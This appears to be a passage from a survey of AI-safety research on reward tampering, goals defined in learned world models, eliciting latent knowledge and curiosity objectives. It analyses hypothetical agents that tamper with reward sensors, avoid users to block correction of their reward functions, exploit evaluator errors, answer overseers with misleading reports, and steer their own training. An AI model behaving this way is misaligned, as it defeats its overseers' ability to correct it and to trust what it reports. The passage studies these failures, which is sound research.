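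The condition still permits some tampering. In the neutral chess position both possible goals give 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the condition. Everitt and Hutter rely on the agent having no incentive to break its sensor in this way. In a small simulation with 20 states, seven reward levels and ten possible goals, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states where the sensor was accurate.

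The designer also has to give the agent beliefs about the goal that match its reward predictions whenever the sensor is accurate. In the simulation, two well-chosen states with sensors known to be accurate were enough to work out these beliefs. The theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open whether an approximate match would be enough. A learned model would need to use an approximate match, because two neural-network predictions almost never agree exactly, so a strict condition would forbid nearly every action. In later work on the idea, de Font Reaulx treats ordinary reinforcement learning as a special case of a decision problem in which a hidden parameter determines what is valuable and reward signals are observations.

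### Rocks, diamonds and the reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse reward tampering. The nodes in these diagrams represent actions, states and rewards, and the arrows show which nodes can influence which others. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an outcome if it can cause that outcome and doing so raises its reward. Such a goal therefore requires a path of arrows from an action, through the outcome, to a reward. A path doesn't prove that the goal exists, because the influence along it may be zero.

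Everitt, Kumar and Hutter explain in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that analysing incentives in this way saves designers from having to guess which agents are safe.

In one example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there. The reward function has one parameter for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1. By mistake, it initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks over the square where the user stands, the user corrects both parameters. Two other squares let the agent flip the parameters itself.

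Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. An agent that accepts the correction can earn 1 per step, for the diamond. If it avoids the user, it can earn 2, for the rocks. If it sets both parameters to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area, it earns 3, which is what a standard reward-maximising agent does.

An agent can tamper with its reward function directly, by flipping a parameter, or with the feedback that trains the function, by avoiding the user. Everitt and colleagues treat both as reward-function tampering because both break the conditions under which the designer expects the function to become correct. In the diagram, both follow a path from an action to the next reward function and then to later rewards.

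The agent can remove this path by judging all predicted futures by its present reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. At time k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ the reward function at time t. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead. In the example, the present function gives two rocks and a diamond a total of 2 − 1 = 1, even if a rewritten function would later give them 3. The agent can get 2 by leaving the parameters alone and collecting only the rocks, so it no longer has a reason to rewrite the function.

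The agent no longer has an incentive to raise its score by rewriting the reward function, but it may now have one to protect the function from correction. If the user corrects the parameters, the agent will later collect the diamond and leave the rocks, an outcome that the current function scores at −1. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, which preserves the designer's mistake.

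Everitt and colleagues avoid this with an agent that plans as if its current reward function would control all its future actions. The agent predicts that it will collect rocks after passing the user, whether or not the user corrects it, so it has no reason to avoid the user. In the published grid, it accepts the correction and then collects diamonds, because it plans each step with the reward function it has at that step. It also has no reason to seek correction, so a user far from its route might never get to correct it.

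Designers therefore have to choose between protecting a good reward function from accidents and being able to correct a bad one. The learning algorithm may also determine which of these they get. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally preserve the reward function, while Q-learning, which evaluates the best available next action, may naturally be indifferent to changes in it.

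These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, an agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The results also assume that the function scores the state of the world and not its own parameters. If the agent takes future changes to the function into account, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

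An agent can also treat the user's corrections as evidence about the intended function, as in value reinforcement learning. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. It may still seek information too aggressively, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. Another version predicts what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It then optimises that function, so it gains nothing by steering the actual corrections. However, it may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

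None of this protects the inputs to the reward function. In a third version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Judging the future by the present reward function doesn't help, because the fake diamonds leave that function unchanged.

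If the agent and the reward function share a camera, faking the picture also blinds the agent, which may deter it from doing so. The robot arm would not be deterred in this way if it had a separate camera to guide its movements. One could in principle reward only an exact sequence of moves, such as one step up, one step right and then a stop, but it would be easier to program those moves directly. Everitt and colleagues also consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its inputs, which makes the goal depend on the learned model.

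### Two models that fit the same rewards

In these examples the agent already knows how tampering works. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would discover how tampering works through ordinary learning. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an agent that should put an apricot on a plate but could produce the same reward signal in other ways.

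The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. Two models fit every reward the agent has received so far, one in which the reward is the number on the box and another in which it is the number the camera reads.

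To find out whether the box model or the camera model is right, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward is then the number on the paper, which refutes the box model. No test can refute the camera model, because the reward is always the number that the camera reads. After the test, an agent that plans for reward will try to control what the camera sees, and unlike a robot that believes in the jumping box, it will be acting on a true belief.

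The full argument concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably kill everyone. Cohen sets out and defends its six assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about an unknown environment. People can think of the camera model, so the agent can too.
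2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them. Cohen accepts that some designs avoid this assumption, such as very pessimistic agents and perhaps agents that stay close to imitating people.
3. It doesn't begin with a strong bias against the camera model. Cohen thinks that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards would have such a bias, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory about computers and memory cells. He expects agents that do useful work in the physical world to model that world anyway, which makes the camera model easier to state.
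4. A test that separates the two models is possible and looks cheap under both of them.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. This is how the argument gets from wanting to control the reward to being able to do so. Cohen thinks that one could avoid it by physically sealing an agent in with its human operator and ending the episode if the seal is in danger.
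6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at a game that it is possible to win. Here the game is a contest with people over resources. The agent can always use more energy to make its camera slightly safer, so the contest has no natural end.

The last two assumptions are needed only for the conclusion about human survival. Even if they are false, a robot that can already reach its camera may tamper with it.

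The value of a test depends heavily on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step by lifting boxes and could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera if the camera model is right, which it considers only 1% likely. A test that takes one step loses 0.6 and gains an average of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for each later step, so it is worthwhile if the robot plans more than 150 steps beyond it. At a probability of 50%, the robot only needs to plan more than three steps beyond it. A mild bias against the camera model therefore gives little protection if the agent has a long horizon, while a short horizon can make the test not worthwhile. Cohen also names short-sighted planning as a way to avoid assuming that tests sacrifice little reward.

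He also concedes that he should have stated separately that a test is possible. If an agent stops receiving rewards and knows it, no future observation can distinguish the box model from the camera model. Its best plan is to act so that it would earn reward under both models, for example by taping a 1 in front of the camera while working to raise the number on the box.

Everitt and Hutter's consistency condition forbids covering the camera if the agent already knows what the sensor will report, but it might not forbid the paper test. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 1% to "the goal is whatever the camera reads" and, because it is equally unsure how its reward arises, also gives a probability of 1% to receiving the high score. The two probabilities match, so the test counts as honest learning. Whether this can happen depends on which goals the designer includes as candidates, which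 Everitt and Hutter leave open.

Cohen disagrees with Everitt and colleagues about which kind of tampering matters. He calls reward-function tampering a phantom problem for model-based agents, because an agent that knows its reward function need not model it as something its actions could change. He thinks the danger is tampering with the inputs. The rocks-and-diamonds agent tampers with its reward function only because its world model includes the parameter squares, so the disagreement is partly about what designers would put into a model.

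The assumptions are informal judgements about agents that don't yet exist, and Cohen doesn't treat them as certain. In deliberately optimistic estimates, he allows a 40% chance that the assumption about rational learning fails for at least 40% of the advanced agents that careless developers would run, and a 25% chance that the assumption about bias fails for at least 35% of them.

### Whether training produces an agent that plans for reward

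These arguments about tampering all concern agents that plan for reward or for something they infer from it. Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement-learning agent as any agent that optimises a reward signal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training does not usually produce such an agent. He predicts that deep reinforcement-learning agents, which learn with neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

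Turner bases this claim on how training works. When an agent gets a reward for picking up trash, the training algorithm strengthens the parts of the network that recognised the trash, moved towards it and put it away. The reward changes the network, but the network needn't contain any goal about reward. Turner also argues that reward is not a kind of utility function, because its role in training is to shape behaviour, not to express how good an outcome is.

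On this view, the robot arm might lift boxes because earlier rewards strengthened box-lifting. It could predict that turning the camera would raise its score and still not do it, since nothing in its network makes it choose actions by their predicted scores. Ring and Orseau's comparison would then be mathematically correct but would not apply to this robot arm.

Cohen replies with a task in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what earns reward and then pursue it. He argues that this amounts to optimising reward deliberately, and that an agent that has learned this strategy for new games would find it useful elsewhere. He accepts that an agent trained only on chess could get very high rewards just by trying to win.

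The video-game example shows that an agent may need to learn from reward, but not that it must value reward regardless of how it is obtained. A person who learns a new game by watching the score may have no interest in points gained by editing the score file. The agent might likewise use the score as evidence of success in the game. Whether it would value an edited score depends on how it generalises from its training, which can't be determined from good performance in ordinary games.

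Cohen also disputes an analogy with people, who don't devote their lives to maximising dopamine, the brain chemical often associated with reward. He says that his opponents treat people as pure reinforcement learners, and he cites innate drives such as sexual attraction as evidence that people are not. If he is right, the analogy gives little support to Turner's prediction, but doesn't count against it either.

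Another reply is that the answer depends on the type of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Decision-time planning is the clearest case, because a robot that plans this way optimises predicted reward, however training affected the rest of its network. Turner's objection is stronger against background planning, where the trained policy may or may not itself plan for reward.

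Even the planning robot would tamper with its camera only if its reward predictor gave a high reward for a picture of the poster. The robot in the earlier examples predicts reward from pictures, so it would expect a high reward and turn the camera. A predictor that had learned to track the box itself would predict a low reward for the poster, at least until the robot happened to see the poster and received a high reward.

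## Arguments about goals defined inside a learned model

A robot that scores its camera's pictures has a reason to point the camera at a poster, which it would not have if it scored the box itself. But the robot has no direct access to the box, only to its camera and what its world model infers from the pictures. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) therefore proposed defining the goal inside the model. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model.

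### Why the agent leaves its camera alone

Hibbard's agent adopts the single most probable model given its history, and treats shorter models as more probable to begin with. The model contains hidden variables, such as the position of the box. The utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h) · u(h, z),

where z ranges over the possible sequences of hidden states. If a lifted box is worth 1 and the model gives a 90% chance that the box is in the air, the utility is 0.9.

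The history includes the robot's actions as well as its pictures. A picture of a lifted box is good evidence of a lift if the robot has just closed its hand and raised its arm, but no evidence if it has just turned the camera towards a poster of a lifted box. In the second case the model still infers that the box is on the table, so the robot gains nothing by looking at the poster.

Hibbard also gives two small examples in which an agent does worse if it fakes its observations. In one, the agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next setting of a switch it can see. The switch keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. If the agent watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining step, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to overwrite its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages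 0.5, so it declines the box. In the other example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent never observes and has to infer from two others, so it again needs unaltered observations.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. Both environments contain some randomness, which is why the agent benefits from continuing to observe. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without observing, so it would neither gain nor lose by blinding itself and would be indifferent.

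He does prove that the agent won't rewrite its own utility function, provided that it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. The agent judges any rewrite by its present goal, so it would also preserve a designer's mistake in that goal, like the reward-protecting agent that Everitt and colleagues describe.

### An accurate model of what?

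In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes that the agent needs an accurate model. He doesn't regard this as a special weakness of his proposal, because an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, if he models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

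This is a fair answer for errors that show up in predictions, such as the jumping box, because the robot can correct them by refitting its model. But a hidden variable can misrepresent the box even when the model predicts every picture correctly. Suppose the variable that the designer takes for "box in the air" tracks "the picture shows a hand around a raised box" instead. The two conditions match in all the robot's records, but they differ when the robot stages the picture by holding its hand in front of the lens. Refitting won't correct this error, because the model predicts the staged picture correctly.

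In Hibbard's proposal, the designer writes a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", with a description and photographs of John Smith, and the agent searches its learned model for a variable that fits. Hibbard accepts that a specification may match nothing or several things, but argues that designers know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work there.

His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), separates learning from acting. A first-stage agent's only goal is to find the model that best explains its history, and a second-stage agent then acts on a utility function. The matching procedure can therefore use a trained model. But an agent that keeps learning may later replace that model, and with it the variable that its goal refers to.

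### When a better model replaces the old one

When an agent changes its model in this way, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and giving the new state the utility of its translation. He looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets either model simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the result directly. The two models should also predict the same observations.

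He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs matched the ends with the ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent's goal became the right end of the longer corridor, as one would hope.

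A goal in the middle of the corridor is harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, its target would have been both third from the left and second from the right, which are different places in the longer corridor. De Blanc's translation gives a utility of 1 to the place second from the right and about 0.5 to the place third from the left, though nothing in the original goal makes this the correct choice.

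De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also considers defining utility on the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, but rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the designer wants, and the agent may manipulate it. Defining the goal in the model discourages this manipulation, but the goal may not carry over when the model changes.

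### The pointers problem

People have world models too, and most of what they care about is in those models. They infer other people's happiness from faces and voices but care about the happiness itself, including that of people they will never meet. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) asks what these inferred things correspond to in the world, or in a machine's model of it.

In his main example, an AI system tries to learn a person's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. Most of the pictures don't show it, so she ranks those worlds as highly as the others. Occasionally a picture shows mass graves, probably in a news broadcast, and she ranks that world low. The system may conclude that she wants such killings kept out of the news, because it has learned what affects her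 estimate of a world rather than what she cares about in the world itself.

The system could ask her to rank its actions instead. She would then have to predict their results, and her model may be inaccurate or lack the necessary concepts. A premodern person, for example, could not have judged a proposal for genetic engineering. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma. If the system uses the person's model, it inherits her mistakes, but if it uses its own, the things she cares about may not be defined there. Some may not exist at all, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts.

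Wentworth does think that many concepts have counterparts. Trees follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different model would find the concept useful.

Even if a learned model contains a variable for what the designer wants, the designer still needs feedback that attaches the goal to that variable. A robot's model might contain one variable for a lifted box and another for a picture of a lifted box, and scores based on camera images would fit both equally well. Better world models should make it more likely that the right variable exists, but they wouldn't make the feedback any better at selecting it.

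In 2020 Wentworth called the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people want. In August 2026, essays on open problems in alignment still linked to his essay.

### Asking the model what it has inferred

A designer could train a second network to answer questions about the world model's internal state instead of finding the right variable in it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, poses this as an open problem. It considers a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that searches for actions that will look good on camera. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and the predictor uses information about the tampering to predict the pictures. The problem is to train the second network, called a reporter, to read the predictor's internal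 state and give true answers about it.

Suppose people train a reporter to say whether the box is in the air by supplying answers for scenes they can judge. Two different kinds of reporter fit all these answers. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into an answer, while a human simulator answers with what a person watching the pictures would believe. After the robot turns the camera towards the poster, the direct translator answers that the box is on the table, but the human simulator answers that it is in the air.

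More training data won't necessarily favour the direct translator, because both reporters fit the answers when people have judged a scene correctly, and only the human simulator fits them when the scene has fooled people. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, explains the difference between the reporters by treating the predictor and the person as two networks of variables linked by probabilities. A direct translator maps the hidden variables in the predictor's network onto those in the person's. A human simulator translates only the observations and infers everything else as a person would.

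A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the pictures are the same, even if the predictor's internal state differs. One proposed remedy is therefore to reward reporters whose answers vary with that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person would be 95% sure that the box is in the air, the reporter answers "no" in a random 5% of cases. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, but they contain no more information about the box than a human simulator's.

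These counterexamples show that a training method could produce a bad reporter, but not that it will. Which reporter training produces depends on which is easier for a network to learn. The random version is a threat mainly where simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's state, which is more plausible the further the predictor's concepts are from human ones.

### Byrnes's account of learned values

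In Hibbard's design, a person writes the specification that ties the goal to the model. Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) instead describes an agent whose goals come from training. The agent has a world model, a value function and a planner, which all keep learning while it is in use. A separate program calculates the rewards. The value function evaluates ideas and plans as well as states, and it assigns a value to each concept in the world model. Each reward raises or lowers the value of the concepts that the learning algorithm credits for it.

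Such an agent can want only what it has a concept of. Byrnes compares it to a person who likes football, a concept she has learned. She couldn't like a pattern she had never conceived of, even if she would find it rewarding once she encountered it. The agent can also come to value things the reward program could never evaluate, such as the idea that the universe is infinite.

He lists five ways in which the learned values may depart from the rewards:

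- **Ambiguous rewards.** A penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying can produce the same training records. A liking for the reward signal itself fits any record.
- **Misplaced credit.** The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once took the first symptoms of flu for falling in love. A learning algorithm can also credit the wrong cause.
- **Conflicting values.** Someone who wants both sweets and good health may throw out all the sweets at a moment when she isn't hungry. One of an agent's values might suppress the others in the same way, and its designers might be unable to predict which.
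- **Ontological crises.** "Do what I want" is a clear goal for an agent that models its designer as perfectly consistent. It becomes less clear once the agent learns that people have contradictory wishes.
- **Manipulated training.** People put their phones on the far side of the room to avoid temptation. An agent that understands its own training might likewise arrange its future rewards to protect its present values.

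Byrnes adds two ways the rewards may differ from what people want. Designers have to write the reward as code, which tends to oversimplify their intention. They may also add rewards that help the agent learn, such as one for curiosity, which might lead the agent to devote itself to ever harder mathematical puzzles.

Byrnes's claim that the value function and the reward function must be misaligned because they take different inputs is weaker than the list. A value function is correct if it equals the expected return, and a function of learned concepts could do that. The ambiguity of rewards is a better argument, since many value functions can fit all past rewards and still assign different values to a new situation. Cohen and colleagues' box and camera models differ in this way. Their agent ends up pursuing the reward, whereas Byrnes's agent pursues whatever its value function favours, which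 may not be the reward signal.

The account also assumes that the agent keeps learning after its release. Byrnes imagines an agent that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and stops valuing human lives above those of ants. An agent with a fixed network would be less prone to such a change, though it could still meet new ideas in conversation. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a substantial revision of his later series, Byrnes argues that today's language models still have large gaps in their ability to carry out long plans on their own, and that progress with them doesn't resolve the risks from agents that learn continually. He still treats the design of the reward function as an unsolved problem.

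### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

Turner objects to a design in which one part of an agent proposes plans and another part, the evaluator, rates them. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) and related essays, he argues that an agent built to find the highest-rated plan is thereby looking for inputs that fool its evaluator. Suppose a flicker of the workshop lamp makes the robot's evaluator output 0.99, while an ordinary successful lift gets 0.9. The robot picks the plan with the flicker, even if its world model correctly predicts that the box will stay on the table.

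With ten possible commands at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ plans of fifty steps, and no evaluator will rate them all correctly. The optimiser's curse implies that a wide search will favour overrated plans. Turner adds that an agent whose goal is a high rating has no reason to avoid such a plan, even when it understands the mistake. An agent that wants the box in the air has a reason to avoid the plan, because the flicker won't lift the box.

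Theorems on misranked policies, including the 2026 result for world models, support the claim that errors exist, but they don't show that a practical search will find a harmful error. One reply to Turner is that real agents compare only two or three plans. How strong this reply is depends on where the plans come from. If a network has learned to propose plans by imitating people, few of its plans are likely to contain a lamp trick. If it has learned to propose plans that the evaluator rates highly, the wide search has already happened during training.

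Another reply is that the agent should account for its uncertainty about the evaluator. It could rate each plan with three evaluators and rank the plans by their lowest ratings. A normal lift with ratings of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 would then rank above the flicker with ratings of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.3. This helps when the evaluators make different mistakes, but if all three learned from the same camera, they may all give the poster 0.95.

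A comment on Turner's essay adds that an agent that understood the optimiser's curse would foresee that searching through all plans leads to a bad one, and would choose another way of planning. The commenter suggests that showing a future language model an article about the curse might be enough. But this assumes that the agent cares about the results of its plans and treats the ratings as fallible advice. An agent that cares only about the rating would count a plan that fools the evaluator as a success.

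The evaluator can also keep learning. If the robot tries the flicker and then detects the box still on the table, the evaluator can lower its rating for similar plans so that the trick stops working. Turner's argument is therefore strongest against an evaluator that never changes. Learning offers less protection when a single mistake does irreversible damage, or when the plan corrupts the feedback, as when the robot turns its camera. Somebody also has to decide which plans count as mistakes, because a plan that the designer considers a trick may be a clever solution by the agent's standards.

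Critics also object that Turner compares a flawed evaluator with an agent that already has the right values, when instilling those values may be just as hard as building a good evaluator. Turner answers that the two designs need different degrees of accuracy. An agent that values lifted boxes can misjudge some plans and still lift boxes, because it isn't searching for the plans it misjudges. An agent that pursues ratings needs an evaluator that makes no mistakes on any plan its search can reach. This is an advantage of Turner's design if training can produce an agent with the right values, but each of Byrnes's five failures is a way for training to produce an agent that values something else.

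## Arguments about lowering prediction error without learning the truth

A designer could avoid writing an evaluator by rewarding an agent only for accurate predictions. This seems to give the agent a reason to learn the truth, but its prediction error can fall in four ways:

- **It learns.** The robot finds out how boxes behave and predicts them better.
- **It seeks easy inputs.** The robot folds its arm, so every picture is the same as the last.
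- **It simplifies what it predicts.** The robot predicts a summary of each picture, and the summary leaves out whatever is hard to predict.
- **It changes the world.** The robot predicts that the box will fall, then pushes it off the table.

Only learning makes the model more accurate about boxes. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent seeks easy inputs in an extreme way, by programming its delusion box to output a predictable sequence.

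### The dark room

The best-known argument about inputs that are easy to predict concerns brains. Predictive processing theories hold that the mind's core aim is to minimise the error in its predictions about its experiences. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) ask why, if this is true, people don't just sit in a dark, empty room. Hunger doesn't answer the question, because it is easy to predict too. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that if he stayed there he would get more and more hungry and then die.

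Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate one reply in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, which is written as a conversation. Karl Friston developed the free-energy principle, according to which organisms survive by keeping their surprise low. The surprise of an observation o is −ln P(o | m), where m is the organism's model. Friston replies that a dark room has low surprise only for an organism whose model assigns darkness a high probability, such as a cave animal.

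Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among 20 ordinary scenes. Darkness then has a surprise of 4.6, and each ordinary scene a surprise of 3.0. The animal is less surprised outdoors, even though it can't tell which scene will come next. But if it relearns these probabilities from experience, it will eventually give darkness a probability of 99% when it is in the room, and the surprise of darkness will fall to 0.01. Friston's reply therefore depends on expectations that experience doesn't easily change, which he attributes to evolution. A robot that learns its world model from scratch has no such expectations unless its designer builds them in.

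Thornton worries that a theory that allows any expectations can explain any behaviour. He imagines camera robots at a football stadium that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot does nothing because it expects pictures to consist of blobs. Another expects texture and wanders until it finds a tartan flag. A third recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that selection would favour the robot with the lowest average surprise in its environment. Clark objects that this assumes somebody assesses the robots on a particular job, and he can't see where the theory specifies one.

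Sun and Firestone compare the reply that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. By the same reasoning, people may dance because they predict that they won't stay still. The mechanism also has a gap, because a thirsty person who predicts that she will drink can remove the error either by drinking or by predicting that she won't, and changing the prediction may be easier.

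Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that an agent holds some optimistic predictions with high confidence, so it acts to fulfil them instead of revising them. That confidence can fall. If a child who thinks she is brilliant at maths discovers that she isn't, she lowers her expectations, and her goal becomes an ordinary belief.

In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone reply that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, so the theory has reintroduced desires. They also give an example of a pessimistic prediction, in which someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to watch her. If people acted to make their predictions true, her expectation should lead her to drink more.

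This objection matters less for a robot than for a theory of the brain, because a designer can give the robot a fixed prediction that the box will be in the air. But that prediction then serves as a goal, and because it refers to a variable in the learned model, it has the same problems as Hibbard's utility functions.

### Adding curiosity

Expecting to be outdoors may get an agent out of the dark room without making it explore once it is outside. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats these as separate questions. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent that minimises its error over a long period will explore, because it can predict better later if it accepts more error now. They propose that it minimises expected free energy, which one can write for a plan as

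G = −(expected log probability of the preferred observations) − (expected information gain).

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose a robot believes a closed box is equally likely to be full or empty, and lifting it will show which. The expected gain is ln 2, or about 0.69, from lifting the box and 0 from sitting still. If the robot has no preference between the observations, it lifts the box.

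Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics, but three of the four had already cast doubt on this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020). They extended free energy into the future in what they considered the more natural way, and obtained a quantity that discourages exploration. They concluded that exploration doesn't follow directly from minimising free energy into the future. An agent that minimises G will still be curious, because somebody chose an objective with a curiosity term, but an agent can minimise prediction error without being curious.

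Sun and Firestone also object that "long-term" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, which lets the theory fit almost any behaviour. A terminally ill person may take an exciting trip even though she will not live long enough for it to improve her predictions. For an artificial agent, the designer fixes the period by setting the planning horizon. A robot with a short horizon has little reason to give up easy predictions now for better ones later.

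*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem in simple games. Its agents received no reward for the task, only for low surprise or for high surprise. In an unchanging maze, the surprise-minimising agent stood still, while the surprise-maximising agent learned to reach the goal. In another game, the task was to catch butterflies that moved at random. The surprise-minimising agent caught them, which left less random movement to see, while the surprise-maximising agent avoided catching them.

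Hugessen and colleagues then let an agent choose between the two objectives before each game, according to which one moved its average surprise further from that of an agent acting at random. This agent consistently found the goal in the maze. The method assumes that control over surprise goes with useful behaviour. That was true in the maze and the field of butterflies, which the researchers designed to show each objective succeeding and failing. But a robot might gain just as much control by switching the workshop lights on and off, without doing anything useful.

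### The noisy TV

Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors gets it out of the dark room, but it can then get stuck in front of a noisy TV, as the Pokémon agent did with animated water. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes this failure to confusing epistemic uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment.

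Suppose a robot can look at a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random, or look in a drawer. Its best prediction for the screen is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. In the drawer, its error starts at 0.5 and halves with each look. If the robot receives its error as a reward, 100 looks at the screen earn 50 and 100 looks in the drawer earn about 1, so it watches the screen.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards of this kind in 1991, and in the same year proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead. With that change, the total reward is about 0.5 for the drawer and about zero for the screen. But a single update gives only a rough measure of improvement. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network, the critic, to estimate the error that will remain after the model has learned all it can. The reward is the present error minus this estimate, which for the screen is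 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Bhaskara and Wang expect the critic to learn faster than the world model because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict, not what will happen.

In a simulated grid that mixed learnable and random events, their method produced a more accurate world model, and did so faster, than rewards for raw error or for rarely visited places. It also beat random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar inputs by how badly one network predicts the output of another, fixed network. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that agents using random network distillation were still drawn mainly to the noisy TV, although some people had claimed that the method avoids it.

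Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that a network with limited capacity will never learn some things that are learnable in principle. The critic classifies these as noise, so the agent stops looking at them. This uses a small network efficiently, but a robot might ignore a complicated lock for the same reason it ignores a random screen. A robot that seeks learnable errors also has no reason to prefer facts about boxes to facts about the tablecloth.

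### When the model chooses its own target

The dark room and the noisy TV both depend on which inputs the agent seeks. A model can also lower its error on a fixed set of inputs if it helps determine its own prediction targets.

Many recent world models don't predict pictures. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network called the encoder turns each picture o into a short list of numbers, its code, z = f(o). A second network predicts the next code from the present code and the action, and training reduces

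‖g(z, a) − z′‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted code g(z, a) and the actual next code z′. The aim is to leave out details such as the exact pattern of a tablecloth.

But the encoder produces the target as well as the input. If it gives every picture the code 0, and the predictor always outputs 0, the error is zero, a failure called representation collapse. The codes contain no information about the box, and more data can't expose the fault, because the model's predictions about its codes are all correct. A model that predicts pixels can't collapse this way, because it has no influence over the pixels it has to match.

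Collapse can also be partial. Suppose one number in the code represents the arm's position, which is easy to predict, and another represents whether the grip will hold, which is hard to predict. If the encoder sets the second number to 0, the prediction error falls, but the robot loses information it needs for lifting. Unlike a value-equivalent model, which omits information that makes no difference to the chosen plans, a partially collapsed model omits information because it is hard to predict.

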